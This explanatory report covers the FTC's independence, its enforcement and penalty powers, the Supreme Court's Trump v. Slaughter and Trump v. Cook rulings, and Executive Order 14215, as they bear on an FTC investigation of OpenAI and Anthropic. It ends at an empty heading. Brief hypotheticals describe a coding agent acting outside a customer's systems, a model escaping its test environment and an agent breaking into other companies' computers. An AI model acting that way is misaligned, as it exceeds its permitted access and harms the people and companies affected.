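# Independence of US regulatory agencies from White House direction, and what it means for AI enforcement

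## Independent agencies and how the Federal Trade Commission enforces the law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the US and shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. On September 30, 2026, it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers their technology may pose to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Three months earlier, the Supreme Court had ruled in Trump v. Slaughter that the President may fire the FTC's commissioners for any reason or none. The President can therefore remove the chairman who oversees the investigation at any time. How this affects the chances of a lawsuit, a settlement or no public action depends largely on how Congress set up the agency and what the agency can do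 to a company that breaks the law.

### What made an agency independent

An independent agency is a federal regulator, usually run by a multi-member board, that Congress designed to have some independence from the President's control. There are dozens of them. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists the National Labor Relations Board, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the Federal Reserve as examples. The model dates from 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate railroads.

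By contrast, a single secretary runs each cabinet department. The President can dismiss the secretary at any time, and no law fixes a term of office or reserves seats for the other party. The Supreme Court has generally required that the President have this power of dismissal over agencies with a single head. The law firm Venable's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners* contrasts those agencies with boards of experts on staggered terms, which were the exception.

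The U.S. Code section *Federal Trade Commission established; membership; vacancies; seal*, most of which dates from 1914, sets out the FTC's design. The President appoints five commissioners with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Each serves seven years, and Congress staggered the first five terms to end after three, four, five, six and seven years. On that schedule, two to four of the five terms expire during a President's four years in office, and the President inherits the other commissioners from a predecessor. Until 2026, a President could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", a restriction lawyers call for-cause protection.

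The other protections depended on that clause. A seven-year term means little if the President can end it at any time, and a minority member who can be fired for dissenting is a weak check on the majority. The U.S. Supreme Court (1935) upheld the clause in Humphrey's Executor, read its three grounds as the only permissible ones for removal, and described the FTC as "an independent, non-partisan body of experts".

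The commission's independence was never complete. The President picks the chairman from among the commissioners, and a 1950 reorganization gave the chairman control over hiring, the assignment of work and day-to-day spending. The other commissioners kept a say in who headed major units and how the budget was divided among programs. A President who disliked a chairman's decisions could name another commissioner as chairman, but the former chairman kept a seat and a vote.

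Members of the minority party also had some power. Under a 1961 plan, the Commission (the commissioners acting by vote) may delegate decisions to individual commissioners or employees. A majority "less one member" can then call such a decision back for review by the whole Commission. When every seat is filled, that takes two votes, which is the number of seats outside the majority party. President Kennedy told Congress that the provision was meant to preserve the bipartisan idea behind the agency.

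The party limit is only a ceiling. The legal analysis *Can two FTC commissioners of the same party constitute a quorum* (2025) pointed out that the wording does not oblige a President to fill the minority's seats, but predicted a court challenge to any President who left them empty. Vacancies do not stop the agency's work, because the statute lets the remaining commissioners exercise all of the agency's powers.

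### Deception and unfairness

The FTC relies mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition" and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The AI investigation concerns the second ban. An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was looking into potential consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Section 5 sets no safety standard for AI models, so the FTC has to show that a company's conduct was unfair or deceptive in the ordinary legal sense.

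The FTC (2025) sets out both tests in a memo on its enforcement powers. A representation, omission or other practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. Suppose a developer advertises that its coding agent cannot act outside a customer's own systems, but the developer's tests have shown that it can. The FTC would have to prove that the claim was likely to mislead and that it mattered to customers, but not that the developer meant to deceive anyone or that any particular customer was deceived.

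Unfairness needs no false statement. It has three parts, and the FTC must establish all of them:

- the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves;
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

The last part of the unfairness test requires commissioners to weigh harms against benefits, and honest commissioners can disagree about the same facts. One may think a product was released too early, while another thinks it is useful and fails at a tolerable rate. A deception case is usually a narrower dispute about what the company told people and whether it was true. An administration's general views on AI can therefore affect an unfairness case more than a case about a false advertisement.

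### Studies and investigations

In consumer protection matters, the FTC compels information from companies mainly through 6(b) orders and civil investigative demands. Journalists do not always distinguish between the two. The FTC's antitrust staff can also use ordinary subpoenas.

A 6(b) order, named after Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, requires a company to file a report or answer written questions about its business, conduct and management. The FTC can use these orders for broad studies without investigating a particular violation, so a company that receives one is not necessarily suspected of wrongdoing. The FTC may publish part of what it learns, as it did in a 2016 report on firms that make their money by asserting patents.

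A civil investigative demand (CID) is part of an investigation of possible lawbreaking. It works like a subpoena, and reporters often call it one, but it covers more. The FTC can use it to demand existing documents, physical objects, sworn testimony and new written answers. When the FTC's consumer protection staff investigate an unfair or deceptive practice, they may use CIDs but not ordinary subpoenas. OpenAI and Anthropic received CIDs, so their case is an investigation of possible lawbreaking.

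A company that objects to either instrument can petition the Commission to narrow or cancel it, and the full Commission rules on the petition. If the company still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to order compliance. The company risks punishment for contempt only if it disobeys the court's order, but ignoring a 6(b) order can also bring a daily penalty starting 30 days after the FTC serves a notice of default.

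The FTC ordinarily keeps its investigations secret. Its staff may acknowledge one if the company has already disclosed it in a press release or public filing, and the Commission may disclose one if it decides that doing so is in the public interest. Most companies prefer not to disclose that they are under investigation, so an inquiry can begin and end without the public learning of it.

### Complaints, lawsuits and consent orders

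To bring a case, the Commission must have "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law or is breaking it, a standard well short of proof. For a complaint inside the agency, Section 5, as printed in the U.S. Code, also requires the Commission to think that a proceeding would be in the public interest. The commissioners may therefore decline to issue a complaint, even when the evidence is strong, if they conclude that the case is not worth bringing.

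The FTC can then proceed in either of two ways, one of which is an administrative case. The Commission issues a complaint, and FTC staff argue it before an administrative law judge, a hearing officer inside the agency. The judge hears evidence and writes an initial decision. Either side can appeal to the commissioners, who issued the complaint and now decide whether the company broke the law. If they find that it did, they issue a cease-and-desist order, and the company has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court for review. The court must accept the Commission's findings of fact if evidence supports them.

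The FTC can also sue directly in federal district court. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets it ask a judge to halt conduct that violates or is about to violate the law while an administrative case proceeds. "In proper cases," it can seek a permanent injunction without an administrative case. The judge in such a suit holds office for life, so neither the Commission nor the President decides who wins.

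Companies often settle before either process ends. In an administrative settlement, the company signs a consent agreement in which it admits no liability, accepts a binding order and gives up its right to challenge that order in court. The FTC then takes public comment, normally for 30 days, before the commissioners decide whether to make the order final. Besides requiring the company to stop the conduct at issue, the resulting consent order may require it to submit to outside audits, delete data or report regularly to the FTC.

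Under the FTC's rules, an administrative consent order usually expires 20 years after the Commission issues it, and a later court complaint that the company has violated the order can start another 20 years. An order signed in 2026 would bind a company until 2046, through at least five presidential elections. But after giving notice and a chance for a hearing, the Commission may reopen an order and change it or set it aside if the facts or the law have changed, or if it thinks the public interest requires this. A company can also request a change, and if it makes a satisfactory showing of changed conditions, the Commission must take up the request and decide it within 120 days.

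### What the FTC can make a company pay

The FTC generally cannot get civil penalties for a first violation of Section 5. *What can you buy for $51,744*, a note for advertisers from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, explains that unfair or deceptive advertising is not normally enough by itself, and something more has to be in place beforehand.

For decades the FTC got around part of this problem by asking courts to order refunds and the surrender of profits under Section 13(b). The Supreme Court ended this practice in AMG Capital Management v. FTC (2021), holding unanimously that Section 13(b) authorizes injunctions but not monetary awards. The FTC Act still gives the agency four main ways to obtain money.

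| Route | What the FTC must show | What a court can award |
|---|---|---|
| Broken order, Section 5(l) | The company violated a final FTC order that binds it, such as a consent order | A penalty for each violation; every day of a continuing failure to obey counts separately |
| Broken rule, Section 5(m)(1)(A) | The company violated an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices, and knew or should have known that the rule prohibited its conduct | A penalty for each violation |
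| Prior notice, Section 5(m)(1)(B) | The Commission had already found the practice unlawful in a litigated case against another company, and this company actually knew that it was unlawful | A penalty for each violation |
| Consumer redress, Section 19 | The company broke a rule, or a final order already covers conduct that a reasonable person would have known was dishonest or fraudulent | Refunds or damages for consumers, but no penalty |

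The maximum penalty has been $53,088 per violation since January 2025, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. A single breach of an order that continued for 30 days would cost at most about $1.6 million. That is trivial for a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models), and the penalty becomes serious only when there are thousands of violations.

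None of the penalty routes fits a first case about AI safety very well. National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026) gives examples of rules on telemarketing, online subscriptions, product reviews and "Made in USA" labels. A developer could break one of these, for instance by making a chatbot subscription too hard to cancel, but none of them concerns a model that escapes its test environment. The prior notice route requires an earlier case that the Commission litigated to a decision. A settlement does not count, so the FTC could not use a consent order with OpenAI as the basis for fining Anthropic over the same practice.

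If the FTC proves that OpenAI or Anthropic misled the public about safety, and the company was under no earlier order and broke no rule, the usual result would be an order about its future conduct. The company could be fined if it then broke that order. A consent order that seems weak when it is announced can therefore still matter, provided that the FTC keeps checking compliance and is willing to act on a breach. Schulze (2026), in *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, wrote for ABC News that the FTC's investigations "can result in civil penalties". That is true in general, but a reader could easily conclude that either company would face a fine simply for misleading the public.

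### Who sits on the Commission

At the start of December 2026, two Republicans, chairman Andrew Ferguson and Mark Meador, held seats on the five-seat Federal Trade Commission, and the other three seats were vacant. Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners in 2025 and has not replaced them with Democrats.

Trump nominated a third Republican, Christopher Mufarrige, in November 2026, after a failed plan to appoint David MacNeil, chief executive of the car accessory maker WeatherTech. Mufarrige already leads the FTC's consumer protection work, which includes the AI investigation. In that job he has overseen lawsuits against Uber, Amazon, Live Nation and Dollar General over alleged deception. His Senate hearing was on December 1, and the administration was hurrying to get its candidates confirmed before Democrats take control of Congress in January, according to Godoy (2026), in *Trump’s latest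 FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing*.

The Commission acts by a majority of the members who take part, so with only two in office, both must agree before it can issue a complaint or accept a settlement. If the Senate confirms Mufarrige, two votes out of three will be enough. Republicans will then hold three seats, the legal limit for one party, and the other two will stay empty unless the President nominates someone from outside the party.

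## How the President gained the power to fire commissioners

When Donald Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, the law still protected them from being fired without cause. The Supreme Court let the firings take effect through a temporary order, and fifteen months after the firings it overruled its 1935 decision upholding that protection.

The Constitution has no clause on firing executive officials. It lets Congress impeach them, vests the "executive Power" in a President, and requires the President to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Supreme Court justices have disagreed for a century about whether those words imply a power of dismissal that Congress cannot limit.

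### The postmaster and the commissioner

The first landmark case was Myers v. United States (1926). An 1876 law required the Senate's consent to remove a postmaster, but President Woodrow Wilson fired Frank Myers, the postmaster in Portland, Oregon, without asking for it. Myers sued for back pay. The Supreme Court ruled against him and held the law invalid. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former President, reasoned that no President can execute the laws alone, so a President must be able to dismiss those "for whom he can not continue to be responsible". This reasoning went well beyond the dispute. The case was about the Senate's power to block a firing, so the Court did not have to decide whether Congress could limit the grounds for firing an official.

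That question came up when President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner two years into a seven-year term. Humphrey had told newspapers that the agency was a publicity bureau for "Socialistic propaganda", as Chief Justice John Roberts recounted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Roosevelt asked Humphrey to resign and, when he refused, sent a one-line dismissal that gave no cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary.

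In Humphrey's Executor v. United States (1935), a unanimous Court sided with the estate. Justice George Sutherland accepted that a President may freely fire "purely executive officers" but held that FTC commissioners were not such officers. He called the FTC's work "quasi-legislative" when it reported to Congress or defined a vague phrase such as "unfair methods of competition", and "quasi-judicial" when it ruled on charges or advised courts on antitrust remedies. He concluded that the FTC exercised no part of the executive power. That conclusion was the weak point of the decision, because the FTC of 1935 could already investigate companies and bring charges against them.

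### How later cases narrowed the exception

Congress created dozens more boards on the FTC's model, and the Court rarely revisited the subject. In Morrison v. Olson (1988), it extended the protection to a prosecutor, voting seven to one to uphold a for-cause clause for an independent counsel, who investigated suspected crimes by senior officials. The Court kept the rule in Humphrey's Executor but no longer accepted the original reason for it. Instead of relying on the "quasi" labels, Chief Justice William Rehnquist asked whether the restriction kept the President from performing constitutional duties. He conceded in a footnote that the FTC's powers, even those it held in 1935, would now count as executive "at least to some degree".

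Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (2010) concerned a board overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC could remove the board's members only for cause, and the Supreme Court assumed that the President could remove SEC commissioners only for cause. The Court held that the combination of the two protections was unconstitutional and left one in place.

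Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2020) held that the President must be able to fire the bureau's single director at will. Roberts now treated at-will removal as the general rule and Humphrey's Executor as an exception for expert boards that did not wield substantial executive power. In a part of the opinion that two other justices joined, he also suggested that Congress could fix the constitutional problem by turning the bureau into a multi-member agency. Collins v. Yellen (2021) applied the same rule to the single director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency. Neither case fully overruled Humphrey's Executor, as Ballotpedia noted, so lower courts still had to follow it.

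### The firings of 2025

Trump tested that precedent early in his second term. In January 2025 he fired Gwynne Wilcox, a member of the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions. In February he fired Cathy Harris of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal. The administration argued that the for-cause clauses were unconstitutional, so the President did not need a cause. Trump dismissed dozens of officials covered by such clauses, and members of at least eight agencies sued, according to the Congressional Research Service.

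At the FTC, Trump inherited three Democrats and two Republicans. He made Andrew Ferguson chairman on his first day in office, and the former chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, as is customary. That left two members from each party while Trump's choice for the empty seat waited for Senate confirmation. In March he fired Rebecca Slaughter, whom he had nominated in 2018, and Alvaro Bedoya. In his letters, he did not accuse either of misconduct. He said their "continued service on the FTC" was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and cited his authority under Article II, the part of the Constitution that deals with the presidency.

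Republicans would have had a three-to-two majority on the FTC once the Senate confirmed the nominee, so Trump needed the firings to control its votes only until then. The lasting effect of the firings was to remove the opposition of Slaughter and Bedoya, who could have published dissents and forced reviews of staff decisions even in the minority.

In May Trump fired the three Democrats on the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which can order recalls of dangerous goods. The case that followed is named after one of them, Mary Boyle.

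### How temporary orders let the firings stand

Trial judges reinstated Wilcox, Slaughter and the product safety commissioners. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the rulings for Wilcox and Slaughter, because only the Supreme Court can overrule its own precedents. The administration then asked the Supreme Court for stays, which suspend a lower court's order while the case continues. The justices can grant a stay without full briefing or oral argument.

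In May 2025, the Court granted a stay in Trump v. Wilcox because it thought the government was likely to show that both boards exercised "considerable executive power". It also found that letting a dismissed official keep using that power would harm the government more than wrongly keeping her from her duties would harm her. Two months later, in Trump v. Boyle, the Court treated Wilcox as controlling and let Trump remove the product safety commissioners. In September it stayed Slaughter's reinstatement without a written explanation and agreed to hear her case before the appeals court had decided it.

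None of these orders decided whether the firings were lawful. But commissioners serve fixed terms, and a later court victory cannot restore the votes they missed. The September stay kept Slaughter off the Commission for nine months while the precedent that protected her was still formally in force. Justice Elena Kagan objected, in a dissent reproduced on Hall Approved's *Trump v. Slaughter*, that the majority had handed the President full control of these agencies "stay order by stay order". This fairly described the practical result, because a commissioner who considered defying the White House during those months could not expect a court to keep her in office, even if she had the better argument under existing precedent.

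### The majority's argument in Trump v. Slaughter

The Court ruled 6–3 for Trump on June 29, 2026. Roberts's opinion began with the text of Article II, which gives the executive power to one person, the President. Because the President cannot do all the work alone, Roberts reasoned, the officials who help must answer to the President. If Congress could keep them in office against the President's wishes, they would be using the President's power without the President's control.

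Roberts also compared independent commissions to a plural executive, in which several people share the power of a president. Most states in 1787 had weak governors who needed a council's consent, and some delegates to the Constitutional Convention wanted a plural executive for the whole country, but the Convention rejected the idea. Alexander Hamilton, one of the Constitution's main defenders, argued that a plural executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility", because voters cannot tell which member to blame. In Roberts's view, an independent commission creates the same problem. If the FTC wrongly drops an investigation, voters cannot remove the commissioners, and under the old law the President could truthfully say he had no power over the decision.

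The Court next asked whether the FTC exercises executive power, and found that it does so in three ways:

- It makes binding rules, for instance on which practices count as unfair or deceptive.
- It enforces statutes and rules through its own in-house cases and can order a company to comply before any court has ruled.
- It sues in federal court and chooses which remedies to seek.

Roberts places the decision to sue at the core of executive authority. This covers everything the FTC might do to punish or restrain an AI company. But the Supreme Court contrasted the power to sue with powers of "an investigative and informative nature", which an agency may use merely to assist Congress. Some protection from removal might therefore still be possible for members of a body that only studied AI companies and reported to Congress. The FTC is not such a body, even when it conducts a 6(b) study.

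Roberts called Humphrey's Executor "a result in search of a rationale" and overruled what was left of it. He listed several incompatible readings of the case from recent litigation. One applied it to every multi-member agency, another only to agencies balanced between the parties, and a third only to agencies that closely resembled the FTC of 1935. Slaughter had argued that Congress relied on the precedent when it designed its agencies. Roberts replied that Congress had gained power at the President's expense and could not claim a legitimate interest in keeping it. He quoted a 2001 article in which Kagan, then a law professor, argued that insulating officials from the President tends to increase Congress's influence over them.

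Roberts also pressed the other side on the limits of its theory. If Congress may protect any official from being fired whenever this seems reasonable, it could take most of the Justice Department out of the President's control. Slaughter offered no firm limit beyond reasonableness, which gave the majority its best practical argument.

### The dissent

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, argued that the Constitution leaves the design of agencies mainly to Congress. Congress creates the offices, and the President can fill the senior ones only with the Senate's consent. In Sotomayor's reading, the President's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed does not include a power to override laws that protect officials from being fired. Even the English king, whose authority the founders thought excessive, had to accept Parliament's limits on removing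 high officers.

The dissent accepted that accountability matters but argued that impartial enforcement does too, and that Congress had found a workable balance between them. Even under the old law, the President influenced the FTC through the choice of chairman and the budget, and the agency's priorities changed markedly from one administration to the next. For-cause protection mainly made it harder to use the agency to punish political enemies or do favors for allies.

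Sotomayor also answered the warning about the Justice Department. She argued that Congress had never tried anything of the kind in the nearly one hundred years that Humphrey's Executor had been law. If it did, courts could use Morrison to strike down a restriction that kept the President from carrying out constitutional duties. She blamed the recent confusion among lower courts on the Supreme Court's emergency orders, since judges had applied the rule for decades with little trouble.

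### The disputed history

Much of the historical argument concerns a debate in 1789, when the First Congress created the Department of Foreign Affairs. The draft bill made the department's secretary "removable by the President". Some members thought that the Senate had to agree to any removal, and others thought that Congress could decide who held the removal power. James Madison and his allies believed that the Constitution had already given the power to the President. They persuaded the House to delete the phrase because it implied that Congress was granting the power. The House replaced it with a clause on who would keep the department's papers "whenever the said principal officer shall be removed from office by the President".

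Roberts concluded that Congress had recognized a power the Constitution gave the President, so no later Congress could reduce it. Madison had made the same argument, telling the House that the legislature had "no right to diminish or modify" executive power. Chief Justice John Marshall later described the outcome in similar terms. Sotomayor replied that the House had decided only whether the President needed the Senate's consent to fire an officer, since no version of the bill addressed limits on the reasons for a firing.

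Her account fits the enacted words better. They imply that a President can remove the secretary but don't specify whether Congress may require a cause. She cited the legal scholar Saikrishna Prakash, who broadly supports the majority's view of presidential power but concluded in 2006 that the 1789 decision did not deny Congress the authority to modify the removal power. Roberts had strong evidence of Madison's view, but his evidence of what Congress had decided was weaker.

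Hamilton's writings are also inconsistent. While campaigning for the Constitution, he wrote that the Senate's consent would be necessary "to displace as well as to appoint" officials. Roberts suggested that by "displace" Hamilton may have meant "replace", and pointed out that by 1793 Hamilton described removal as part of the President's executive power. But Joseph Story and James Kent, two leading commentators of the early nineteenth century, understood the earlier passage to be about removal.

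Some of the dissent's examples are weak. Sotomayor quoted Madison's view that the Comptroller of the Treasury, who settled public accounts, should not serve at the President's pleasure. But Madison's proposal gave the Comptroller a term of years "unless sooner removed by the President". The dissent also relied on the Sinking Fund Commission of 1790, which managed the national debt. Two of its five members were the Vice President and the Chief Justice, whom the President could not fire from their main posts, but the other three were Cabinet secretaries whom he could fire at any time.

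The evidence for the dissent is much stronger from 1887 onward. Congress protected members of the Interstate Commerce Commission from being fired without cause that year and later did the same for dozens of agencies, and Presidents of both parties signed the laws. Roberts answered that a long practice can still be unconstitutional. He cited INS v. Chadha (1983), which ended the legislative veto, a power that let a single house of Congress cancel an executive action, although Congress had adopted nearly 300 such veto provisions over 50 years. Chadha gives the majority only limited support, because the Constitution states explicitly how both houses and the President must take part in making a law but has no comparable text on removal.

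### Gorsuch's warning about the FTC's other powers

Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but wrote separately about the power the President had gained. Over decades, Congress had given independent agencies broad authority to write rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it expected them to keep some distance from the White House. The Court removed commissioners' protection from being fired but left that authority in place. "The ability to judge disputes in-house remains, but now the house is white", Gorsuch wrote. He described a business out of favor with the President's party that escapes one agency's investigation, then faces a hostile rule from a second agency and an in-house case at a third.

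The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court's Reckless Hubris* (2026), sharply critical of the majority, called this concurrence the starkest account of the decision's practical dangers. Gorsuch doubted that Congress could easily take the powers back, because a President would probably veto any attempt. He wanted the courts to act instead, by enforcing limits on how much lawmaking Congress can delegate, striking down vague laws and sending more disputes to judges and juries.

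Such a program could also help companies that the FTC investigates. Gorsuch cited the FTC's power to define and prosecute "unfair or deceptive" practices as an example of excessive delegation, and the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic is based on the same language. If other justices agreed with him, a developer accused of unfairness would have a stronger argument that Congress never gave the agency clear enough instructions.

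A company might also argue that the whole FTC Act is invalid without its for-cause clause, because Congress would not have created the agency without that protection. The law firm Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* noted that the Court left that question undecided. The argument is unlikely to succeed, because in Free Enterprise Fund and Seila Law the Court removed only the invalid protection and let the agency keep operating.

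### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, the Court protected a member of the Federal Reserve Board, which sets interest rates. In August 2025, Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor whose term runs to 2038, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The law allows a President to remove governors "for cause", and Trump argued that he had cause. A trial judge ordered that Cook stay in office while she challenged the removal.

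The Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four, to suspend that order. Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the three justices who had dissented in *Slaughter*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) sets out three main holdings. First, courts can review a President's claim to have cause and can keep a governor in office during the lawsuit. Second, a governor must receive notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, though an exchange of documents may be enough. Third, the for-cause clause is constitutional, a point the government had not disputed but Justice Clarence Thomas had raised in dissent.

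The majority based the exception for the Federal Reserve on history. The First Congress created a national bank in 1791 whose directors answered to private shareholders, and the President could remove only five of the 25 directors of the second national bank. Roberts concluded from these banks that the founders believed politicians should not manipulate the currency, and he treated the Federal Reserve as the banks' successor.

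This is hard to reconcile with Slaughter. If early Congresses could limit the President's control over monetary policy, the Constitution did not put every important government function under the President's control, and the Court needed to explain better why Congress could not make a similar choice for consumer protection. The Federal Reserve also does much more than the early banks did, including fining the banks it supervises. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined Roberts in Slaughter, dissented in Cook and saw "serious tension" between the two decisions. Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* lists as open questions whether the ruling will last and whether the exception covers the Federal Reserve's work outside monetary policy.

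Cook may still lose her seat. The Court did not rule on the allegations, and Brookings observed that Trump could try again to remove her with proper notice, although he would probably need important new facts to win. Even so, she has protections that FTC commissioners have lost. To remove a Fed governor, the President must state a serious reason, hear the governor's reply and be ready to defend the decision in court.

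### What the Court left open

Slaughter formally concerned only the FTC's commissioners, but its reasoning will probably determine whether the President can fire members of most similar boards. In *Supreme Court Rules FTC Commissioner Can Be Fired*, the law firm Keller and Heckman expects Trump to prevail in the dispute over the product safety commissioners. The Washington appeals court has already held, in Harris v. Bessent, that he may remove members of the Merit Systems Protection Board, and the Supreme Court declined to review that ruling, according to Justice Connection's *A Justice Department Afraid to Say No*.

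Roberts expressly declined to address the judges of specialist courts that Congress created outside the regular judiciary, such as the Tax Court and the Court of Federal Claims. Sotomayor saw no reason to treat them differently. The majority regards rulings by executive agencies as exercises of executive power, so it will eventually have to explain how a tax judge differs from an FTC commissioner who decides a case.

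The opinion is less clear about officials below commissioners. The law distinguishes principal officers, such as commissioners, from inferior officers, who have significant authority but work under a principal officer's supervision. Below them are ordinary employees. In United States v. Perkins (1886), the Court held that Congress may restrict the removal of inferior officers whom department heads appoint. *Slaughter's Silence* (Bednar, 2026) points out that Roberts neither cited Perkins nor limited the ruling to principal officers. The opinion refers repeatedly to the President's "subordinates", which could include almost anyone in the executive branch. Roberts's earlier opinions usually included a sentence reassuring the civil service, but this one did not.

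Bednar, who writes about the federal workforce, still thinks only the narrow reading is defensible. The Court had agreed to decide whether to overrule Humphrey's Executor, which concerned principal officers, and Gorsuch described the holding in those terms. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, was more struck by the broad language and told the ABA Journal that it could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. The government has encouraged the broad reading. Its lawyer acknowledged at oral argument that the logic of its position extended to inferior officers and perhaps to career civil servants.

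The Congressional Research Service noted that administrative law judges' protection from removal is also in doubt. This may have limited effect at the FTC, because the President can fire the commissioners, who have the last word inside the agency. The staff's protections matter more. FTC lawyers gather the evidence and recommend whether to bring a case, and civil service law generally allows their dismissal only for reasons that promote the efficiency of the service. If the courts adopted the broad reading, the President could order a lawyer fired for pursuing a company the President wanted to protect.

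Bednar expected the administration to cite Slaughter in pending cases, including those over the firing of immigration judges and federal prosecutors. He doubted that judges could do much to protect employees even if they rejected the broad reading. Most federal employees must first appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, whose members the President can now remove, and many have found other work by the time a court rules.

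Federal employees were already fearful before the decision. In a recent survey that Bednar cited, 22.5 percent were confident they could report a suspected violation of law without retaliation, down from 72 percent in 2024. He attributed the decline to the administration's broader treatment of the civil service and thought Slaughter would add to the insecurity, even if courts never extended the ruling to ordinary staff.

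## How the White House directs an agency's policy on AI

Officials the President can fire have a strong reason to follow the President's instructions. The White House began sending instructions to independent agencies in February 2025, sixteen months before the Supreme Court decided Trump v. Slaughter. Some apply to every agency, and others set out how the FTC should treat AI companies.

### The clauses of Executive Order 14215

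An executive order is a written command from the President to officials in the executive branch. Trump signed Executive Order 14215 on February 18, 2025, four weeks before he fired Slaughter and Bedoya. The order, published by the White House as *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*, made it official policy to ensure "Presidential supervision and control of the entire executive branch". Independent agencies must align their proposed rules, legal interpretations, spending and priorities with the White House, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explained in *President Trump Issues Executive Order Asserting Greater Control Over Independent Agencies* (2025).

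Since 1981, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs has reviewed important draft rules from cabinet departments. Presidents Reagan and Clinton, who designed the process, exempted independent agencies' rules. Trump's order ended that exemption, so the FTC must now send the office every significant rule before publishing it, both as a proposal and in final form. A rule is significant if, for example, it would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year or raises new legal or policy questions. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Reins in Independent Agencies* (2025) lists an exception for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy.

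The White House can also limit later penalties through its control over rules. If the commissioners wanted to write a rule on the safety of AI models, the White House could delay it. Without the rule, a developer that misled customers about safety would still face no fine for a first offense.

The order also gives the White House more control over agencies' spending. After Congress approves an agency's budget, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which is part of the White House, releases the money in portions called apportionments, which the agency cannot legally exceed. Trump told OMB to compare independent agencies' spending with the President's priorities and to adjust their apportionments where necessary. OMB may forbid spending on particular activities or projects if the restriction is lawful, but the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits the President's power to withhold money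 that Congress has appropriated.

Several clauses set up routine supervision. The chairmen of independent agencies must regularly consult OMB and the White House's domestic and economic policy councils. OMB sets performance standards for the chairmen, reports to the President on how well they meet them, and approves their agencies' strategic plans. Each agency must also create a White House liaison post and fill it with a political appointee. Cabinet departments have had such liaisons for decades, mainly to handle political appointments, so the post alone is weak evidence of interference in cases, but it does give the White House a regular contact inside the FTC.

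Under the order's broadest clause, the opinions of the President and the Attorney General on legal questions bind all federal employees in their official work. No employee may present a contrary interpretation as the position of the United States, whether in a rule, in guidance or in court, unless the President or the Attorney General allows it. The order uses the civil service law's definition of an employee, which includes officers the President appoints, so it covers the FTC's commissioners as well as its staff.

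### What the order reaches in an individual case

The order does not require the FTC to ask the White House before it opens an investigation, files a complaint or accepts a settlement. The review process covers only rules and steps that lead to rules. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *Declaration of No Independence* (2025) that the order, if it stands, "effectively eliminates any political and policy independence" at the FTC and similar agencies. That reasonably describes the order's effect on policy, but in individual cases the order gives the White House only indirect control.

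The clause on legal interpretation is the most powerful of these indirect controls. Suppose FTC staff conclude that a developer acted unfairly by releasing a coding agent that broke into other companies' computers. The Attorney General could issue an opinion that Section 5 does not cover harm to people who never used the product. FTC lawyers could no longer argue otherwise in court, and the commissioners could not adopt a different reading in deciding an in-house case. The opinion would end the case without naming the developer, and would protect its competitors from similar cases. But federal judges do not have to accept the Attorney General's reading of a statute, so an opinion that supported an FTC case would not guarantee that the agency won it.

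The spending clause is harder to apply to a single company. OMB could bar the FTC from hiring outside technical experts for AI investigations, but that would weaken all of them. If OMB restricted spending on only one investigation, a court or a congressional committee could more easily recognize the restriction as a favor to the company.

Courts have hardly tested the order. The Democratic National Committee challenged the clause on legal interpretation because it feared that the President would dictate election law to the Federal Election Commission, a bipartisan agency. Judge Amir Ali dismissed the suit in June 2025 because the party had not shown that the White House had applied the clause to the commission or was about to. He did not rule on whether the clause is lawful.

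An older dispute concerns whether a President may make a decision that Congress assigned to someone else. The FTC Act gives the Commission, not the President, the power to issue a complaint. Peter Strauss, a scholar of administrative law, argued in 2007 that in such cases the President is an overseer and not "the decider", and may press officials or fire them but not make the decision for them. Kagan took a broader view of presidential power in her 2001 article, though she made an exception for independent agencies. Slaughter makes the distinction between overseeing and deciding less important in practice. The order contains no penalty for a commissioner who ignores it, but since June 2026 the President has clearly been able to fire one who does.

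### The AI Action Plan's instruction on old cases

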